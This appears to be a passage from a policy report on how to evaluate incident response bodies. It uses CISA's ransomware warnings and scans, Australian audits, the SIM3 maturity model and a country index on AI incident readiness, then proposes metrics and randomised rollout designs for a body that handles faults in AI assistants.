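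The United States may soon provide an example. Most American organisations still report cyber incidents to CISA voluntarily, but the agency sent a mandatory reporting rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The 2024 draft would have covered an estimated 300,000 organisations, according to Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026). If the final rule is similar, the number of reports will jump even if the number of attacks stays the same. CISA also introduced a more detailed report form in November, so figures from before and after may not be comparable.

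A response body can partly tell whether reports are rising because of a new law, growing trust or growing harm. A new law should produce a jump on its start date, and only among the organisations it covers. Growing trust should bring more first-time callers, near-misses and minor cases, while the number of serious cases stays about the same. If harm is growing, serious cases should also rise in records the body doesn't control, such as vendors' support logs and insurance claims.

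The number of reports received measures activity, as do most of the figures in CISA's review of 2025. According to Ribeiro's *CISA 2025 Year in Review focuses on driving security and resilience*, the agency triaged more than 30,000 incidents, published over 1,600 cybersecurity products and led 148 exercises. Service quality is separate from activity and covers how quickly the body answers and whether callers can follow its advice. Avoided harm is the difference between the harm that occurred and the harm that would have occurred without the body. Funders care most about avoided harm, but it is the hardest to measure.

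### CISA's warnings and scans

CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification Initiative warns organisations of an intruder in their network before the intruder steals or locks their files. Researchers and companies send CISA tips, and its staff contact the victims.

| Period | Warnings | Result that CISA reported |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | More than 60 | "Many" victims removed the intruder in time |
| All of 2023 | More than 1,200 | Warnings prevented encryption at 154 or more health-care organisations |
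| 2024, to November | 2,131 | None beyond the count |
| Late 2022 to August 2025 | More than 4,300 | "Potentially" $9 billion in damage averted |

The service appears to be fast. In *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You*, DeGrazia recounts an interview with Dave Stern of CISA, who said the agency could reach a victim in less than an hour and usually did so on the day it received the tip. Some recipients suspected a scam, which can delay their response.

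The evidence of harm avoided is much weaker. CISA says early alerts "prevented" encryption in at least 154 health-care organisations in 2023. But Cybersecurity Dive, reporting on the agency's review of that year, said CISA had warned "more than 150" health-care organisations. The two figures are so close that CISA may have counted every warning as a success. Without a warning, some of these organisations might still have found the intruder themselves, and some intruders might have given up.

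The $9 billion estimate has a similar problem. It works out at about $2.1 million for each of the 4,300 warnings. Elsewhere CISA cites an industry estimate that a business spends an average of $1.85 million recovering from a ransomware attack. At that average, the agency would have had to stop about 4,900 attacks. The $9 billion might include losses to customers and the wider economy, but DeGrazia gives no method, so readers can't check.

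Cybersecurity Dive reported that Stern, who led the programme, resigned in December 2025 rather than accept a forced reassignment. If CISA had published what happened after each warning, outsiders could now see whether his departure made a difference.

CISA also scans organisations' internet-facing systems for known flaws for free. CISA (2025) analysed 7,791 critical infrastructure organisations that were enrolled between August 2022 and August 2024. That is about 2.6% of the number the draft reporting rule would have covered, although the two groups do not match exactly. CISA says in *Cyber Hygiene Helps Organizations Mitigate Ransomware-Related Vulnerabilities* that participants typically reduce their risk and exposure by 40% within a year. The 40% figure comes from a before-and-after comparison of volunteers, who may already have been planning to improve their security when they signed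 up.

CISA's earlier analysis, *Cybersecurity Performance Goals*, tracked nearly 3,500 organisations that had enrolled before April 2022 and found positive trends in two security practices. Tracking a fixed group is more reliable than averaging over everyone enrolled at the time, because a few hundred careful newcomers can improve the average even if no existing member has fixed anything. But this method cannot show what the same organisations would have done without the scans.

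The best evidence on whether recipients act comes from a related pilot. In 2023, CISA sent 1,754 notices about internet-facing devices with flaws that ransomware gangs were known to use, then scanned the devices again instead of asking owners what they had done. Owners had patched, otherwise protected or taken offline 852 of the devices (49%). But if 30% of the owners would have acted anyway, the notices account for only about 326 of those 852 cases. CISA could estimate that share by contacting owners in random order when staff cannot reach them all at once, then comparing the owners reached on Monday with those still waiting on Thursday.

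A response body for AI incidents could check its own warnings in a similar way. After warning the 600 clinics about the hormone-test leaflet, it could ask the assistants on their websites the patient's question. It would need to ask each assistant about 36 times, or 21,600 times in total, because even a faulty assistant usually answers correctly.

### What auditors can find

Outside auditors can examine parts of an agency's work that the agency has not examined itself. GAO, the US Government Accountability Office, reviewed CISA's services for industrial control systems and interviewed 13 outside organisations. Twelve described good experiences and seven described bad ones. One complained that flaws reported through CISA often took more than a year to become public. Thirteen interviews can uncover a problem but can't show how common it is. CISA had not fully measured customer service for these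 products, according to Industrial Cyber's *GAO uncovers mixed feedback on CISA's OT cybersecurity services*. Defense Daily's *CISA Lacks Metrics To Assess Support For Communications Sector, GAO Says* reports that GAO also found CISA had no metrics for its support to the communications sector and had not evaluated the feedback it received.

An agency without such measures will struggle to show what a budget cut has damaged. In August 2026 the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026) complained in a letter to GAO that "little is known" about how staff cuts had affected CISA's services. In its new strategy, CISA promises that within 180 days, by late April 2027, it will have an approach to measuring outcomes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2030 Sets Out 'Aggressive, Anticipatory' Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026).

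A 2024 audit by the Australian National Audit Office examined Services Australia and AUSTRAC, the country's financial intelligence agency, which both have to deal with their own incidents. The auditors compared each agency's procedures and practice with the government's security rules and judged both agencies "partly effective".

| Agency | What it had | What the auditors found missing |
|---|---|---|
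| Services Australia | An incident response plan, software that monitors logs, and regular backups | Deadlines for triage and escalation, a defined approach to investigations, and tests of whether it could restore its backups |
| AUSTRAC | Incident procedures, software that monitors logs, and reports on lessons from past incidents | Deadlines for triage and escalation, records of how it analysed minor events, tests of its backups for disaster recovery, and use of those lessons to update its procedures |

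Much of this would not have shown up in a questionnaire. In the government's own survey, 82% of comparable agencies said they had an incident response plan, and Services Australia had one too. The auditors also asked whether anyone had tried restoring the backups. They concluded that neither agency was well placed to keep operating or recover after a significant incident.

The two agencies agreed to all 19 recommendations, but in September 2026 OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach still sat in a Services Australia inbox for almost 36 hours. A follow-up audit could check whether the agency had set its triage deadlines by then.

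Auditors could test a response body by phoning it at three in the morning with an invented incident, as long as the director knew in advance and the auditors ended the call if a real incident came in. They could also pick 30 closed cases at random and ask the callers what happened next. They may have to leave some details out of the published report, as the Australian auditors did after consulting the Australian Signals Directorate about which details attackers could use.

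### Rating a team's maturity

Computer security teams often use SIM3, the Security Incident Management Maturity Model, to assess how well organised they are. The Open CSIRT Foundation, a non-profit, maintains it, and TF-CSIRT, the European association of response teams, uses it to certify members. SIM3 has about 45 parameters in four areas: organisation, people, tools and processes. Assessors give each parameter a level from 0 to 4. The table shows the levels for one parameter, how people can reach the team in an emergency.

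| Level | Meaning | At a response body |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody has dealt with it | Nobody knows who answers at night |
| 1 | Staff know the arrangement, but it is not in writing | Everyone knows to ring the deputy director |
| 2 | Staff have written it down | A rota is pinned to the wall |
| 3 | The head of the team has formally approved it | The director has signed and issued the rota |
| 4 | Someone above the head of the team regularly checks it | The board reviews the rota and the record of missed calls |

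SIM3 would be a useful checklist in the body's first year. One of its parameters covers how a team keeps working when people fall ill or leave, which matters a lot if only three employees can test models.

A good score shows that a team has sensible arrangements and that somebody in authority has approved or checked them. It does not prove that callers get correct advice, or that they call at all. A team could reach level 4 for its incident categories without having a category for harm that involves no intruder, and it would then handle the clinic's report badly despite its orderly, well-documented procedures. A new team of five people with little in writing might score poorly and still help the clinic.

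### Comparing countries

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) applies a similar approach to 24 countries. It uses public documents up to 31 August 2026 to assess them on 22 indicators, one of which covers AI incident response. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and its contributors include AI companies such as Alibaba and Baidu as well as academics from several countries.

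| Tier | Evidence a country needs |
|---|---|
| S | An emergency plan that covers AI; a review after an incident; coordination between agencies or a record of recovery; and an exercise or a real case |
| A | A plan; at least one of coordination, a review or a record of recovery; and an exercise or a real case |
| B | A plan, and at least one of coordination, an exercise or a real case |
| C | A plan, an exercise or a real case |
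| D | None of the items in tier C |

Ten of the 24 countries reached tier S or A. Only six did so for reporting incidents and near-misses, and seven for sharing information and holding exercises across borders, compared with 16 for monitoring signs of risk. The 13 high-income countries, including Australia, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, were better prepared overall than the eight upper-middle-income countries, such as Brazil and China. The remaining three, Egypt, Ethiopia and India, were about as prepared overall as the upper-middle-income group. The conference gives each country a tier for each indicator but deliberately avoids an overall score or ranking.

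Public documents can show that a plan exists, but a country could reach tier A without ever helping a clinic. A plan, a rule on coordination and one exercise in more than two years could be enough. The criteria do not cover speed, the quality of advice or whether small operators may call.

The method can also underrate countries. General cybersecurity rules don't count unless they mention AI, so a country whose CSIRT already accepts AI incidents under its ordinary plan may get no credit for it. A government that keeps its reviews secret will look less prepared than one that publishes them. The conference warns that finding no evidence of an arrangement does not mean a country lacks one. Its figures are more useful for finding gaps than for judging how well a country responds.

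### Four measures for a response body

A body for small operators could publish four figures each year. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in telling operators | The median time from when a provider's staff first flag an event to when the operator confirms receiving a notice | 5 days |
| Help for those with nobody else | Callers helped who had no other support ÷ all callers helped | 900 ÷ 1,500 = 60% |
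| Recurrence | Closed cases in which the same fault is present 90 days later ÷ closed cases retested | 12 ÷ 300 = 4% |
| Reach among the smallest | Organisations with fewer than ten staff that answer the annual test warning ÷ all such organisations | 5,400 ÷ 12,000 = 45% |

The median delay in notifying operators has to include those who are still waiting. If seven of nine operators received notices after 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 29 days, and the other two have heard nothing after 40, the median is five days. Leaving out those two would cut it to three. The body should also publish the longest delays, because the median can be short even when a few operators wait for months. The body can't count events that a provider has never disclosed, so an auditor would need to check a sample of the provider's records.

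The handler can find out who had other support by asking callers whether anybody else has been able to help with the problem. This is better than asking whether they have an IT company, because a company that manages passwords and backups may know nothing about language models. If the share of callers without other support fell to 20%, the body would mostly be duplicating help available elsewhere. But it should not aim for 100%, because it could reach that by turning away hospitals with serious cases.

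Recurrence is easy to underestimate because a fault like the clinic's would lead to a call from any one clinic only about once every 1,000 days. Even if the vendor had repaired nothing, there would be a 91% chance that the clinic did not call about the fault in the next 90 days. The body therefore has to retest closed cases itself, using the question that exposed the fault.

The body should compare its reach among small and larger organisations. If 80% of the larger organisations answer the test warning but only 45% of the smallest do, it should spend more of its time on the smallest. The number of members is a poor measure of reach because organisations can belong to a scheme without knowing it, as may have happened with some statewide memberships after the Multi-State ISAC lost its federal funding. Calls per organisation are also hard to interpret, since a small charity with one chatbot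 will have fewer incidents than a hospital with 40 AI tools.

### Estimating the body's effect

None of the four figures shows what would have happened without the body. To estimate that, researchers need similar organisations that it doesn't serve.

In a matched comparison, evaluators pair each clinic in the body's constituency with one outside it that has a similar number of patients and uses a similar assistant, then compare how long faults last after the first complaint. The dates should come from vendors' support and change records, which exist for both groups. Evaluators should not compare the number of reported incidents, because clinics with somebody to call will report more. Matching can't remove every difference. If clinics choose whether to join, the ones that do may have more careful managers, and evaluators would then credit the body with the results of that care.

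A staggered rollout deals with this better. A new body can rarely serve every district from the start, so it can draw lots to decide which districts go first. Researchers then compare how much the outcome changes in those districts and in the districts still waiting. In this invented example, the outcome is the share of faults stopped within a week of the first complaint.

| Districts | Before the launch | Six months after | Change |
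|---|---|---|---|
| Already served | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| Still waiting | 30% | 40% | 10 points |

The estimated effect is 30 − 10 = 20 percentage points. Without the waiting districts as a comparison, the body would have claimed all 30 points, including the 10 that probably came from something else, such as better products or news coverage.

Researchers need about 95 faults in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 60% at the usual 5% significance level. They need more if many of the clinics share a vendor, because one decision by that vendor can stop the fault at all of them on the same day.

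Serious harm is much harder to study because it is rare. In the budget described earlier, 18,000 organisations had 400 serious cases a year, or 2.2 for every 100 organisations. If each case occurred at a different organisation and the body prevented a tenth of them, researchers would need about 66,000 organisations in each group to have the same chance of detecting the difference over a year. A single country's body therefore probably cannot prove that it prevents serious incidents, but it can find out whether it stops faults sooner.

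Warnings can also make the body's effect look smaller than it is, because they protect patients in districts still waiting for its help. If the body tells a vendor about a dangerous leaflet, the vendor will remove it for customers in every district. Researchers can reduce the problem by drawing lots among vendors instead of districts, provided that most clinics use only one vendor.

A lottery is fairer than starting with the districts whose officials have the best contacts, though some people will object to making anyone wait for help. The body can still accept emergency calls from every district. If a pharmacy in a waiting district reports that its chatbot is recommending dangerous doses, the handler helps at once. The researchers still count that pharmacy with the waiting districts, because if they moved it, the lottery would no longer be the only thing deciding who is in each group.
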